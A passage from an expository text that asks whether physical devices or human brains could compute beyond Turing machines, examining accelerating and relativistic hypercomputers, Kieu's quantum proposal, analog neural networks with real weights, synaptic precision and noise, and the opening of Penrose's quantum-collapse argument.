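Proponents of black-hole computers reject the third premise, because general relativity allows spacetimes in which no single slice determines everything else. This objection matters for the modest physical thesis, but it gives little reason to think that brains exceed Turing computability, since they contain no black holes. Quantum measurement also seems to conflict with the premise, since its results are random. But if the laws determine computable probabilities, the earlier theorem about randomised machines shows that randomness can't make an uncomputable function computable.

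The fourth premise excludes devices that depend on infinitely many digits of some physical quantity. This premise fails in Pour-El and Richards's wave example if one measures the initial wave by height alone. Chaotic systems satisfy it for any fixed length of time, though longer predictions need more digits. A defender of hypercomputing neurons could therefore accept that the laws of physics are computable and still claim that neurons reliably use digits far below their noise level.

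The known laws of physics are incomplete, because no accepted theory combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Still, in 2018 Copeland and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence against the bold physical thesis. The gap in the laws would be relevant to brains only if it affected matter at the temperatures and energies of living tissue, where existing theories have passed every test so far.

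## Could any physical machine compute what a Turing machine cannot?

A physical machine that solved the halting problem would refute the modest physical thesis, which holds that every function a physical system can be used to compute is Turing-computable. Several people have designed such machines on paper, but each design needs an infinite amount of something, such as speed, smallness, running time or precision. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, but at any moment it has used only a finite amount of each.

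### Machines that speed up

In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently described a process in which each step takes half as long as the one before. Copeland later studied Turing machines that work this way. Suppose that the first step takes half an hour, the second a quarter of an hour, and so on. The time taken by the first *n* steps, in hours, is

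1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2^*n* = 1 − 1/2^*n*.

This is less than one hour for every *n*, so the machine completes infinitely many steps within the hour. Many writers call it a Zeno machine, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divided a journey into ever shorter stages. Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, gives a program with which it would decide whether a program *p* halts on an input *x*:

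1. Write 0 in the first cell of the output tape.
2. Run *p* on *x* for one step, then run it again from the start for two steps, then for three, and so on.
3. If *p* halts in any of these runs, write 1 in the first cell.
4. After an hour, read the first cell.

If *p* halts, it does so after finitely many steps, and the machine reaches that point before the hour is up. If *p* never halts, the 0 stays. An ordinary Turing machine can run the same program, but we can never be sure, at any point in the run, that a 0 is final.

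The program works because the content of the first cell changes at most once. Potgieter's second example concerns the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. The machine searches the whole numbers a hundred at a time, writing 0 in the cell before each search and 1 whenever it finds a pair. The cell ends at 0 if the pairs run out. Otherwise it keeps switching between 0 and 1, and the machine's description doesn't determine what the cell contains after an hour. The philosopher James Thomson had raised this problem in 1954 with a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often in a finite time. Thomson thought the lamp's final state would be contradictory. Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers only the moments before the end, so it doesn't determine the lamp's final state.

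*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (Müller, 2011) argues that Benacerraf's reply leaves the Zeno machine without an output. If nothing follows about the state of the first cell after an hour, reading the cell reveals nothing about *p*. Adding a principle that a cell changes only when the machine changes it creates another problem. A machine that writes the digits of π one after another into the same cell would have to leave the last digit there, but π has no last digit.

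A weaker principle seems to avoid both problems. Suppose only that if a cell has held the same symbol from some moment up to the end of the hour, it still holds that symbol at the end. This gives the right answer for the halting program and leaves the π cell undetermined. Müller considers limiting the machines to problems like halting, but objects that an unchanged 0 counts as output only if the infinitely many steps together cause it. Such a cause may be strange, but it isn't contradictory.

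The physicist Karl Svozil suspected another contradiction, because Turing's proof seems to apply to accelerating machines too. The proof uses a machine that halts exactly when the halting program's output is "never halts". Ord replies that no accelerating machine can do this, because the output "never halts" becomes final only after all the steps are over, when the machine has no step left in which to respond. But Potgieter shows that no Zeno machine can solve the halting problem for Zeno machines.

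The physical difficulties are more serious. If the head moves one centimetre at each step, it must travel faster than light by the 47th step. In 2001, the mathematician E. Brian Davies proposed avoiding this with a machine that performs some operations and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which does the same, without end. Because the parts shrink, they have less far to travel at each stage. Davies also tried to deal with the heat that such fast machines would produce.

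The design is consistent with Newtonian mechanics, and Davies aimed only for consistency with the physics known in 1850. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, questions the value of this consistency, since Newtonian mechanics fails at the small scales the design depends on. If the first machine is a metre wide and each copy is half as wide as the last, the copies reach the size of an atom after about 33 halvings. Davies accepted that atoms and quantum mechanics make the machines impossible in our universe.

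### A computer outside a black hole

Relativistic computers avoid both problems because the computer runs forever at its usual speed. The observer follows a different path through spacetime, on which only a finite time passes before the computer's entire endless run is in the observer's past. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky suggested the idea in 1990, and Mark Hogarth developed it in 1994. It requires a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, which contains an endless path that lies entirely in the past of a single event. Einstein's equations have solutions of this kind, including some that describe rotating black holes.

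Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, worked out a version with a rotating black hole. Such a black hole has an outer and an inner horizon. Copeland and Shagrir describe the computer and the observer as two communicating Turing machines, here called E and O. Combined with the route given in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009), the procedure is as follows:

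1. O receives a program *p* and an input *x*. It writes 0 in its output cell, which means "never halts", and sends *p* and *x* to E.
2. E stays outside the black hole and runs *p* on *x*. If *p* halts, E sends O a signal. Otherwise E runs forever and sends nothing.
3. O falls through the outer horizon towards the inner one. As it nears the inner horizon, E's clock runs faster and faster relative to O's, without limit.
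4. When O reaches the inner horizon, its own clock shows a finite time, but E's entire future is already in its past. Any signal from E has arrived.
5. If O has received a signal, it has replaced the 0 with a 1. The cell now shows whether *p* halts.

Both machines are ordinary, and the extra power comes from the way spacetime connects them. Early critics objected that the observer would die. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), this objection applies to a black hole that neither rotates nor carries a charge, because everything inside it falls to a single point and growing tidal forces tear it apart. In a slowly rotating black hole, the singularity is a ring that the observer can avoid, and the tidal forces are negligible. Németi and colleagues suggest that people might someday build a relativistic computer. However, an observer who has crossed the outer horizon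 can't send the answer back to Earth.

### Objections and replies

The tidal forces may be survivable, but the computer also has to run forever without a fault. The philosopher Tim Button pointed out in 2009 that a machine which needs an unbounded amount of matter and runs for an infinite time will malfunction with probability one. If the chance of a fatal fault were one in a billion each year, the machine would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten billion, and no chance of lasting forever. It could have some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks shrank so fast that they added up to a finite total. A fault would also be hard to notice, because a broken computer sends no signal, and O takes the lack of a signal to mean that *p* never halts.

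*Can somebody explain this to me?* raises further difficulties. Endless time is useless without endless memory, because a machine with finite memory either halts or starts to repeat itself. An infinite memory would have infinite mass, so one contributor argues that it would fill the universe or collapse into a black hole. Another replies that an infinite universe could supply infinite matter for the memory and still have plenty left over. Ruling out unlimited memory would also rule out Turing machines, but a Turing machine has used only a finite amount of tape at any step, whereas a relativistic computer may have to complete an infinite computation.

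According to Landauer's principle, erasing information produces heat, so a computer that erases data forever needs infinite energy. A computer with unlimited tape could in theory avoid this requirement by never erasing anything.

The effect that compresses the computer's endless time also raises the frequency of its signals. When a year for E takes one second for O, visible light from E reaches O as gamma rays, at about 1.6 × 10^22 cycles a second. The frequency of later signals rises without limit. Defenders reply that some other Malament–Hogarth spacetimes avoid this unlimited shift.

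Stray heat is harder to deal with. A working computer gives off radiation, and the spacetime would concentrate an infinite amount of it into a finite time. One contributor argues that this energy would destroy the spacetime, so we cannot assume that a solution of Einstein's equations will stay the same once it contains a computer. Another replies that the laws of physics permit universes whose starting conditions prevent this buildup, but concedes that such conditions would be astronomically unlikely.

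It is also unclear whether nature allows Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture, which remains unsettled, holds roughly that every physically reasonable spacetime has a single slice that determines everything else. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes have no such slice, so if the conjecture is true, relativistic computers are impossible. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) examines this connection.

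Etesi and Németi argue that a better design can avoid the published obstacles. They distinguish what an idealised device could compute under a chosen physical theory from what a device could compute given everything we know about the actual universe. They argue only that classical general relativity allows an idealised device to compute more than a Turing machine. Obstacles such as the size or lifespan of our universe do not count against this claim, since they would also prevent a real computer from completing most Turing-computable calculations. This narrower claim answers several of the objections, but it does not imply that anyone could build the device.

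Classical general relativity also leaves out quantum mechanics. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* argues that quantum effects prevent any infinite gain in computing time. The simplest case has no gravity. The observer accelerates while the computer coasts, and less time passes for the observer, as for the travelling twin in the well-known paradox. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat, a phenomenon known as the Unruh effect, and greater acceleration means more heat. Let α be the computer's running time divided by the observer's time *τ*. If the observer can withstand temperatures up to *T*, then

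ln α ≤ π*kTτ*/*ħ*,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature, the right-hand side is about 1.3 × 10^14 for each second that the observer waits. This allows enormous gains, and the acceleration needed would crush a person long before the heat became a problem. But α remains finite, and a finite gain only makes an ordinary computer faster.

The paper derives similar limits for several curved spacetimes and concludes that quantum effects rule out hypercomputation in Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. The argument assumes that the observer has a body, so it doesn't cover an observer travelling at the speed of light as pure information. Apart from that exception, it is a stronger objection than the practical ones because it applies even to a perfectly reliable machine with unlimited memory.

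### Kieu's quantum proposal

Ordinary quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can, so they can't solve the halting problem. In the early 2000s the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a different kind of quantum device, designed to solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients (a Diophantine equation), whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, had completed a proof that no Turing machine can do this for all such equations.

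A computer can search for a solution by trying one set of numbers after another, but if there is none, the search never ends. Kieu's idea was to have a quantum system find the best candidate out of infinitely many. Light can serve as an example, because a light wave of a given kind contains a whole number of photons. The number of photons of each kind represents one unknown in the equation. As *Hilbert's Incompleteness, Chaitin's Ω number and Quantum Physics* explains, the device must have an energy function equal to the square of the polynomial *P*:

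*E*(*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ) = *P*(*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ)².

A square is never negative, so the lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and at least 1 if it does not. For the equation *x*² − 7 = 0, the energies for *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 49, 36, 9, 4 and 81, and they go on rising after that. The lowest is 4, so the equation has no whole-number solution. For *x*² − 9 = 0, the energy is zero when *x* = 3. *Numerical simulations of a quantum algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* gives the harder example

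(*x* + 1)³ + (*y* + 1)³ − (*z* + 1)³ + *cxyz* = 0,

where *c* is a fixed whole number. When *c* = 0, this is the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem, so it has no solution in whole numbers from zero upwards.

The device still has to reach its state of lowest energy, or ground state. *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem* proposes to do this gradually:

1. Prepare a system with a simple energy function in its ground state. Lasers can produce a suitable state.
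2. Over a time *T*, slowly change the simple energy function into the one that represents the equation. By the quantum adiabatic theorem, a system very probably stays in its ground state if the change is slow enough.
3. Count the photons and put the numbers into the polynomial. If the result is zero, they solve the equation.
4. If the result isn't zero and the system is in its ground state, the equation has no solution.

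The difficulty is knowing whether the system has reached its ground state. If it has ended up in a higher state, a non-zero result does not show that the equation has no solution. How slowly the system must be changed depends on the gap between its two lowest energies during the process, which nobody knows in advance. Kieu argued that the required time is finite for every equation, but that is not enough, because the running time of every program that halts is finite too. If a program could compute a long enough time *T* from the equation, a Turing machine could presumably simulate the device for that long and solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

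Kieu proposed a test for recognising the ground state. *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* proves that the test works for systems with two states and argues that it extends to systems with infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Warren Smith, as well as Amit Hagar and Alexandre Korolev, found that Kieu had no successful test. They also pointed out that no Turing machine can determine when the system has reached the solution, so operating the device would already require hypercomputation.

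Another objection, raised by Andrew Hodges in 2005, is that the device must be set up and maintained with infinite precision. Suppose the equation contains the term 2*y*² and the device represents the coefficient 2 with an error of one part in a billion. When *y* is a million, the error changes the value of the polynomial by 2,000, and a change of 1 is enough to make a solution fail. Since the smallest solution of an equation can be arbitrarily large, no fixed precision is enough for all equations.

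### Is hypercomputation a myth?

Martin Davis, who helped to show that Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable, became the best-known critic of such designs and called hypercomputation a myth. Nayebi divides the objections of Davis and others into two groups. The first is that some designs contain an infinity that nobody could build, and the second is that others rely on a physical effect without explaining how anyone would use it to compute. Davis also argued that some designs produce uncomputable results only because their inventors built in something uncomputable, such as neural network connection strengths that are exact uncomputable numbers.

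Copeland and Ord reply that Turing's proof leaves open what physical devices can do. Ord writes, "The solvability of such problems is a matter for physics and not mathematics." Ord does not think brilliant people's failure to design a hypercomputer is good evidence that one is impossible, and compares the subject to non-Euclidean geometry. Carl Friedrich Gauss kept quiet about that geometry because he feared other mathematicians' reactions, and in 1915 Albert Einstein used geometry of this kind to describe gravity. Copeland and Shagrir concede that nobody has shown any of the designs to be physically realistic, though they think relativistic computers come close.

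Copeland and Ord are right that mathematics alone can't settle whether hypercomputation is physically possible, but that doesn't make both answers equally likely. Physicists accepted Einstein's use of non-Euclidean geometry because measurements confirmed the resulting predictions, but no measurement yet supports hypercomputation. The known designs also tend to fail when someone replaces an idealised part with a real one, because this removes the infinity that gave them their extra computing power.

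Repeated failure does not show that every future design will fail, so Nayebi looks for a more general argument. One comes from an unpublished manuscript by Gandy, whose theorem about machines with discrete parts did not cover analog devices. Let β(*J*) be the longest running time among those of the first *J* programs that eventually halt. Gandy claimed that, under standard physical laws, nobody could design an analog machine that correctly decides which of the first *J* programs halt unless they already had an upper bound on β(*J*). Anyone with such a bound would not need the machine, because they could run each program for that long on an ordinary computer and see which ones halted.

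Gandy offered this as a challenge, not a theorem, and recognised that it might fail for machines whose behaviour depends on a single quantum. Kieu considers the quantum device similar to such machines and finds Gandy's idea of an analog machine too narrow. He adds that the claim would also fail if physical theory had something uncomputable built into it, and argues that quantum mechanics does, in a sense. Even so, the challenge shows that a designer needs a reason to think the device will be right about programs that run for longer than anyone can calculate.

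### What a brain could supply

A human brain is warm, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. The table compares what each design requires with what a brain has.

| Design | What it needs without limit | What a brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating machine | Ever faster steps | Nerve impulses that last about a millisecond; after 37 halvings, a step would be shorter than one vibration of a chemical bond |
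| Shrinking machines | Ever smaller working parts | Cells about ten micrometres across; 17 halvings would make one smaller than an atom |
| Black-hole computer | Endless computing time within a finite wait, and unlimited memory | Almost no difference in the flow of time; over eighty years, gravity makes the top of an upright brain age about 30 nanoseconds more than a part ten centimetres lower |
| Kieu's quantum device | Exactly tuned energies and a reliable ground state | Tissue at 37 °C that constantly exchanges heat with its surroundings and is far from its lowest energy |

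A brain therefore has none of these resources. A person could in theory be the observer in the black-hole design, but the extra computing power would come from the black hole, and a simple radio receiver could replace the person.

Even an idealised person, who can always add another sheet of paper and work for another year, will never have finished infinitely many steps. Potgieter attributes the apparent power of hypercomputers to dropping this restriction to finite but unbounded resources. To hypercompute, a brain would need something that more paper and time can't provide.

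Müller lists the infinities that various designs require, including infinitely large machines, infinitely fast movement and infinitely precise measurement. A brain is obviously not infinitely large or fast, but whether it lacks infinite precision is less obvious, because the voltages and timings in its neurons seem to vary continuously.

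## Do analog signals make the brain more than a digital machine?

A digital computer works on strings of distinct symbols, while an analog computer works on quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Neurons seem to use both. A neuron either sends an impulse or doesn't, but its membrane voltage, the strength of its connections and the timing of its impulses vary by degrees. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as an on-off device. Siegelmann (2003) recounts in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* that the researchers who discussed their model split between those who liked its simplicity and those, led by Ralph Gerard and Gregory Bateson, who thought the continuous quantities mattered.

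Continuous quantities alone do not let a machine compute more than a Turing machine can. Siegelmann notes that some earlier models of analog computers were computationally weak. Piccinini's *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* points out that if space is continuous, almost any moving object goes from one uncomputable position to another. If that were enough to refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, the question would be trivial. Piccinini concludes that a quantity is relevant to computation only if an observer can use it to learn the values of a function.

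### One weight that holds all the answers

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag designed a continuous machine that could meet this requirement, because its inputs and outputs are ordinary strings of 0s and 1s. The machine in Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, is an analog recurrent neural network. It has a fixed number *N* of artificial neurons, and their connections may form loops. Each neuron holds a value between 0 and 1, and all of them update together:

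*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = σ(Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*) + Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*u*ⱼ(*t*) + *c*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of neuron *i* at step *t*, the *u*ⱼ are the inputs, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers called weights. The function σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves the numbers in between unchanged.

The network's computational power depends on its weights. If they are whole numbers, every neuron's value is always 0 or 1, so a network of *N* neurons has at most 2^*N* states and is a finite automaton.

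If the weights are fractions, a single neuron can store a string of any length. *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (Costa and Leong, 2013) describes a code that writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3 in a base-4 number. The string 10 becomes 3/4 + 1/16. To put another 1 in front, the network divides the value by 4 and adds 3/4. The neuron then works like a stack of cards with only the top card showing, and two such stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head. According to Siegelmann, a network of 886 neurons with fractional weights can compute everything a Turing machine can.

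Arbitrary real weights take the network further:

| Weights | Time allowed | What the network can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Unlimited | What a finite automaton can |
| Fractions | Unlimited | What a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | Polynomial in the length of the input | The class P/poly, which includes some uncomputable problems |
| Any real numbers | Exponential | Every yes-or-no problem about finite strings |

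P/poly contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a hint. The hint must be the same for all inputs of a given length, and its size can grow only polynomially with that length, but it need not be computable. *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (Siegelmann, 1995) gives the example of a halting problem with its inputs written in tally marks. There is only one input of each length, so the hint can be a single bit that gives the answer.

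A single weight can store all these hints. Number the programs, and let *w* be the base-4 number whose *p*th digit is 3 if program *p* halts and 1 if it never does. Suppose that the first program halts, the second never does and the third halts. Then *w* begins 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, which is 0.859375, and the later digits add a little more. The network loads *w* into a neuron and repeats two operations:

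1. **Read.** Multiply the value by 4, subtract 2 and apply σ. The result is 1 if the leading digit is 3, and 0 if it is 1.
2. **Shift.** Multiply the value by 4 and subtract the leading digit, which brings the next digit to the front.

Leaving out the later digits, the first three readings go as follows:

| Program | Value | 4 × value − 2 | After σ | Answer | Value after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
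| 1 | 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | Halts | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | Never halts | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Halts | 0 |

The later digits would not change these answers. Because the code uses only 1s and 3s, the exact value never lies between 1/2 and 5/6, so the network never has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers. To answer a question about program *p*, the network counts down from *p* as it reads and outputs the *p*th answer. Siegelmann and Sontag's version uses base 9 and stores a description of one circuit for each input length. A 16-neuron part of the network retrieves these descriptions.

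### How many digits a neuron could hold

Each shift multiplies any error in the value by 4, so an error of one thousandth in *w* makes the answers unreliable after about four readings. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the first *t* steps of any such network depend only on a number of digits proportional to *t*. So no finite computation needs infinite precision, but the precision needed grows without limit as computations get longer.

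Suppose the weight were a length of about one micrometre, roughly the width of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Each further binary digit halves the tolerance. After 13 digits the tolerance is about the size of an atom. After about 96 it is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, below which physicists doubt that length means anything. The code above uses two binary digits for each answer, so even this impossible precision would settle only 48 programs.

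Measured synapses are much less precise. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that connected the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how precisely the cells control size. From these differences, the team estimated that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

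Later estimates are similar or lower. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues found 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after strong stimulation. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues reanalysed the first region by a different method and found 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Size is only a proxy for strength, so a synapse might hold finer detail in some other form, but that detail would have to affect the next neuron despite noise.

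In *Why I Am Not a Super Turing Machine*, Lokhorst (2000) names heat, environmental radioactivity and the unreliability of neurons as sources of noise. Heat alone makes the voltage across a membrane with capacitance *C* fluctuate by about √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. For a cell of 100 picofarads at body temperature, the fluctuation is about 6.5 microvolts. A neuron's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, so if heat were the only source of noise, it would have about 15,000 distinguishable levels, equivalent to about 14 bits.

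Other noise is much larger. The channels that let ions through the membrane open and close at random, and many synapses in the hippocampus release no transmitter for more than half of the impulses that reach them. The timing of impulses can still be fairly precise. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly applied the same fluctuating current to neurons in slices of rat cortex, and the impulses came at the same moments to within a millisecond. At that precision, the timing of one impulse within a 30-millisecond window can carry about five bits of information.

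A brain could reduce the noise by averaging over *n* independent neurons, but only by a factor of √*n*, so each extra binary digit of precision takes four times as many neurons. Averaging over all of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons would add about 18 binary digits. A brain could also spread a long number over many synapses, with a few digits in each. At 4.7 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, it could store about 5 × 10^14 bits. This memory is finite, and a digital computer can store the same bits.

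Siegelmann and Sontag concede at the end of their paper that their work may be irrelevant to human cognition, since researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also suggest that precision might be limited only for observers and in interactions with the environment, which would not count against their model because its inputs and outputs are binary. But heat and unreliable synapses disturb neurons even when no one is observing them.

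### What noise does to the network

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen prove that a wide class of noisy analog networks can decide only what a finite automaton can. The theorem assumes that noise moves the network's state at random after every step, that this noise satisfies a mild continuity condition, and that the network must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The limit holds however small the noise is, whatever real numbers the weights are, and however long the network runs. It also applies to networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by the timing of impulses.

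The proof goes roughly as follows. Each input would lead to a single state without noise, but noise turns this into a spread of probabilities over many states and smooths away any fine detail in that spread. All the possible spreads then fall into finitely many groups, each containing spreads so similar that the network can't reliably treat them differently afterwards. These groups can serve as the states of a finite automaton.

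Maass and Sontag later proved a stricter limit on such networks in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*. They consider Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and so occasionally moves a state a long way. With this noise, no network can reliably determine whether a string of any length began with 0, because each step reduces the difference between the two cases by at least some fixed fraction. If the fraction is one per cent, then 23 steps later the probability of the output "began with 0" differs by less than 0.8 between the two cases, so the network can no longer be right 90 per cent of the time in both. For long strings, its output can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols.

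The theorem is about what a network of fixed size can do with inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't mean that people must forget how a sentence began. Transistors are noisy too, and a laptop that nobody repairs will eventually lose any bit it stores. How soon depends on the fraction lost at each step, which can be extremely small. An idealised person can also write things down, and a finite automaton with unlimited paper is a Turing machine. Such a person could compute more than a Turing machine only if the noise had an uncomputable bias and the person tallied it for long enough, as with Ord and Kieu's coin.

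Siegelmann accepts that continuous noise can reduce analog networks to finite automata or less, but points out that other kinds of randomness do not. A network with exact real weights keeps its full power if its only randomness comes from coin-like neurons that output 0 or 1. A network with rational weights even gains power from a coin whose bias is an arbitrary real number. The theorems about noise therefore apply to brains only if neural noise is continuous. Thermal noise in a membrane is continuous, and it disturbs the quantities that would have to hold the digits.

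Schonbein (2005), in *Cognition and the Power of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, examines three objections to analog accounts of the mind and accepts only the one based on noise. Noise limits the computational power of analog systems to what digital machines can match, and supporters have not explained how to build an analog system that avoids this limit. Schonbein doesn't conclude that the brain is a classical digital computer, because other kinds of systems can also compute.

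### Measuring the next digit

Reading a physical quantity also takes time, even without noise. From about 2007, Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker studied Turing machines that use a physical experiment as an oracle. In one example, the unknown number is the height of the tip of a wedge that lies on its side. The machine fires a particle at the wedge from a height it chooses, and detectors register whether the particle bounces up or down, which shows whether the tip is below or above the particle's path. Each shot halves the range of possible heights, giving the machine one binary digit.

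If the tip is perfectly sharp, every shot takes about the same time. But if it is slightly rounded, a particle that hits close to the middle bounces almost straight back and drifts slowly towards a detector. The waiting time is then inversely proportional to the distance from the middle, so each digit takes about twice as long as the one before. If the first digit took a millisecond, 41 digits would take about 70 years. Beggs, Costa and Tucker found that in other experiments, such as weighing an object on a balance, the time also grew exponentially with the number of digits. They conjectured that this is true of every reasonable measurement.

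Costa and Leong show that something similar happens inside the analog network. The function σ has sharp corners at 0 and 1, much like the sharp wedge. With a smooth S-shaped curve instead, a network working in polynomial time can use its oracle effectively only a logarithmic number of times. Doubling the length of the input then adds only a fixed number of queries. With unlimited time, a noiseless machine could still read every digit, but slow measurement makes a hypercomputing neuron even less useful.

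### Where the digits come from

Davis objects that such designs only return something uncomputable that their inventors built in, and this objection would apply even if neurons were perfectly precise and fast. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, Davis (2002) writes that "non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs", and that the weights in Siegelmann's networks are such inputs. The network above solves the halting problem only because *w* was defined as the list of answers. If the weights are computable numbers, even ones with endless digits like π, the network can compute no more than a Turing machine, because its first *t* steps depend on only finitely many digits, and a program can calculate those digits and use them to simulate the network.

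The same is true of Siegelmann's proposals for physical systems. In one, a particle bounces between mirrors and ends up at a position that encodes the output. The shape of a single mirror can encode the hints for inputs of every length, but anyone making that mirror would already need the hints. Costa and Leong accept that a system with real-valued constants might behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate, but they deny that this means anyone could set the constants to solve a chosen problem.

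Siegelmann has two replies. The first is that nature doesn't depend on what people can measure or build. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses, the gravitational constant and π, even though nobody can measure the masses or the constant exactly. Siegelmann argues that the chemical and physical processes in neurons are also based on exact real values, so no finite description captures them.

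This may be true, but it supports only a weak conclusion. (π is computable, so it adds nothing.) A brain with random weights would be like Ord's mineral with rods of uncomputable length. No Turing machine could simulate such a brain exactly forever, but the person who had it would be no better at mathematics.

Siegelmann's second reply is that a network could start with rough weights and learn more digits as it runs, because step *q* of a computation needs only about *q* digits of the weights. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related result by Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann. Networks in which some weights change over time have the full power of analog networks, even if the changing weights only switch between 0 and 1 and the fixed weights are fractions.

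This partly answers the objection that synapses are imprecise, since the synapses that change would need only two strengths. But the neurons' values would still have to be precise to many digits. If the synapses change according to a computable rule, a Turing machine can follow that rule too. If the changes come from the surroundings, so does the extra power. If the changes are random, they don't compute the answer to any particular question.

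Lokhorst rules out the genome as a source of uncomputable weights in the brain. A human genome has about three billion letters, and a finite text can't contain an endless uncomputable list or instructions for generating one. If human brains have uncomputable weights, the weights must therefore come from physics or chemistry, and other physical systems should have them too. One possible reply is that only the human brain uses them, but this doesn't explain why the brain should be special. Lokhorst compares this reply to René Descartes's view that an immaterial soul acts on the brain but on no other organ, which doesn't explain it either.

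Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, are more sympathetic. They consider analog networks a plausible model of the brain because the model covers every level of power from finite automata to machines beyond Turing's limit, depending on the weights. They hope neuroscientists will be able to test hypotheses based on it. The model's breadth is useful for comparing hypotheses, but it also means that the model's success wouldn't show which weights the brain has, since a network with fractional weights could fit the same measurements.

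### Nicolelis and Cicurel's hybrid brain

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue more broadly in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. In their theory, the brain is a hybrid digital and analog computer. The digital part consists of impulses travelling along loops of nerve fibres. These impulses create electromagnetic fields, the analog part, which act back on the neurons and help to coordinate activity across the whole brain.

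Nicolelis and Cicurel argue that a digital simulation must break the continuous part of brain activity into steps, and that the resulting errors will grow. They add that the equations for the brain's many interacting parts have no exact solutions, and that a brain keeps rebuilding itself as it learns, so nobody can separate its software from its hardware. They also distinguish digital information from what they call Gödelian information, which they describe as analog and part of the living tissue. They think no string of bits can fully express it.

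Some of this has experimental support. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak electric fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the neurons' voltage by less than half a millivolt but clearly affected when the neurons fired. A model of the brain that includes only impulses and synapses may therefore leave out something important.

But a model can include these electromagnetic fields, which obey well-known equations. Weihrauch and Zhong's theorem gives good reason to think that the fields' behaviour is computable when differences between them are measured by their energy. An equation can be computable even if no simple formula solves it. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no general solution in simple formulas, but programs calculate it to high accuracy. A program can also change the connections in a simulated brain as the brain learns, just as it can change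 the course of a simulated river.

The growth of errors is a more serious problem. Nobody could measure a living brain precisely enough for a simulation to keep matching it, and Nicolelis and Cicurel may well be right that no one will ever copy a person's brain so exactly that the copy goes on to think the same thoughts. But noise would also make the real brain behave differently if it started again from the same state. Their argument would therefore count against a Turing-equivalent brain only if the lost detail did something that a simulation with its own random noise could not, such as answering a class of questions that no program can.

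## Could quantum gravity put a non-computable step in neurons?

Penrose's proposal places the uncomputable step in the collapse of a quantum state, which physics describes only incompletely, so it does not need infinitely precise voltages. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines two or more states, such as a particle being in two places. Left alone, the superposition follows the Schrödinger equation. But a measurement always finds just one of the states, and standard theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement, and this open question is called the measurement problem.

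Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, retrace the reasoning that led Penrose to collapse:

1. Gödel's theorem shows that no computation can capture mathematical understanding. (This step is disputed, for the reasons given earlier.)
2. Understanding is something the brain does, so some physical process in the brain must be non-computable.
3. That process must lie where present physical theories are incomplete, but still matter at the scale of the brain.
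4. The only serious candidate is the collapse of quantum states.

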